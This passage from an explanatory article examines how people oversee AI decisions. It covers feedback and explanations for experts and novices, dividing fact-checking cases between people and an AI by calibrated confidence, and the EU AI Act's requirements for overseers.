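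Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that correcting participants' overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how little weight they gave the AI's evidence would have raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists described earlier, by contrast, gave their own reading nearly the right weight and the AI's far too little. The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If they are right, amateurs need feedback on their own accuracy, and professionals need feedback on the system's.

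The form of the feedback may matter too. In the image-sorting experiment, seeing the right answer each time did not change how much people delegated. But students judging prospective jurors used an accurate equation more after getting detailed feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. Neither study compared experts with novices. Correcting people's view of themselves can also backfire, as it did with the tutorial that made some people's reliance on AI less appropriate.

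Feedback takes only seconds to read, but it can take months to find out whether a new employee was a good choice or a diagnosis was right. Supervisors also need feedback on many cases, because a short run of results can mislead them. Someone who is right 80% of the time could easily score 65% or 95% on 20 cases by luck alone.

Explanations are the least reliable help for novices, who are more likely than physicians to adopt them without question. De Vries and colleagues cite research in which explanations persuaded people to accept an AI system's answer even when it was wrong. In their own experiment, 11 physicians and 10 medical students assessed broken forearms in children with two systems. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment with reasons, while the other let users test and compare their own ideas. The researchers suspect that students did worse with the second system when its output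 was wrong, but they found no significant differences between students and physicians, and the experiment was too small to detect any but very large ones.

Seeing two opposing explanations in a debate may be safer for novices than seeing only one. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with mainstream views became more accurate with debate (from 64% to 71%) but less accurate with a single adviser (from 63% to 56%). Explanations take time to read, and checking them can take much longer. The freelancers spent 20 minutes per question and still missed GPT-4's errors.

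### Choosing who handles each case

Organizations can also change which cases people handle, without trying to change the people. Agarwal and colleagues used their fact-checking task to work out how to do this. For each statement, an AI system based on GPT-4o estimated the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted the estimates to match how often such statements were true, so calling a statement true when the estimate is 80% will be right 80% of the time, as will calling it false when the estimate is 20%. At 50%, the system's answer is as likely to be wrong as right.

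The researchers then measured how often people were right after seeing each estimate. When the estimate was 50%, people were right on 62% of statements, because they could look things up and the AI couldn't. When the estimate was 81%, people were right on only 79%, so they would have done better to follow it. By this comparison, people should judge statements with estimates between 33% and 69%, and the AI should judge the rest.

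About 2,000 new participants then tried several ways of dividing the work. The last column shows the average time people spent per statement, counting the statements the AI decided alone.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people alone | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
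| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

In the fourth row, the AI decided a slightly wider range of cases than in the last. Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to either one, but showing people the AI's estimate for their share added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. For every 1,000 statements, people working alone on the uncertain ones would spend about four and a half hours and add 14 right answers to the AI's 733. If people decided every statement after seeing the AI's estimate, they would spend more than 12 hours and get 10 fewer right answers than the AI alone.

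The chest X-ray study reached a similar conclusion. Dividing the work this way does not require knowing who is an expert. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that tailoring the division to each participant's effort, early accuracy or understanding of the task would have improved results very little. But all their participants were members of the public, and people in a group that included professional fact-checkers might differ more from one another.

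Better AI leaves less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues used people's responses to the older model's estimates to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. Under the best division of work, people would handle 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with the older model, and would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%. If people saw the model's estimates and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The new model's true accuracy is probably higher than estimated, because in 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked, the answer in the database was wrong or ambiguous.

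Dividing cases this way requires probabilities that match how often the system is right, and enough cases with known answers to set the limits. If a system reports 95% confidence in every answer, its confidence scores can't be used to pick out the cases that need a person. The fact-checking rule also treats all errors as equally bad, so a hospital looking for aneurysms would need different limits. People who see only the uncertain cases also get less routine practice, which they may need if the system fails.

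### What the EU requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act focuses more on the people who supervise AI than on how organizations divide the work. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants, grading students and some medical devices. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

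Both duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. Under that agreement, they apply to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and grading, from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

The evidence supports making competence at the task a minimum requirement for supervisors. Beginners usually followed wrong advice more often than experienced people did, and hours of research did not make up for the freelancers' lack of expertise. But people who are good at a task may still not know how to oversee a system that does it. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked domain experts to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most started by grading every test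 themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. Participants later suggested focusing on tests where an error was more likely or would matter more, such as those with unusual answers or those that students had narrowly failed.

Training helps only if it teaches people to find errors. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on AI and still did much worse when some recommendations were wrong. De Vries and colleagues cite a study of AI-based hiring that gives some support to Article 14's emphasis on awareness. In that study, people who knew that the system could make mistakes reviewed its output more thoroughly and showed less automation bias. But Article 14 mentions only automation bias, not algorithm aversion, so an overseer who is well aware of automation bias could still reject a lot of good output.

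The Act does not specify how to measure competence. Job titles and years of service predict very little, though employers may be tempted to use them. Employers could instead have candidates review a set of outputs with known errors mixed in, and count both the errors they fix and the correct outputs they spoil. A highly qualified candidate, like the controlling expert in the earlier example, could fix most of the errors and still do more harm than good by spoiling correct outputs.
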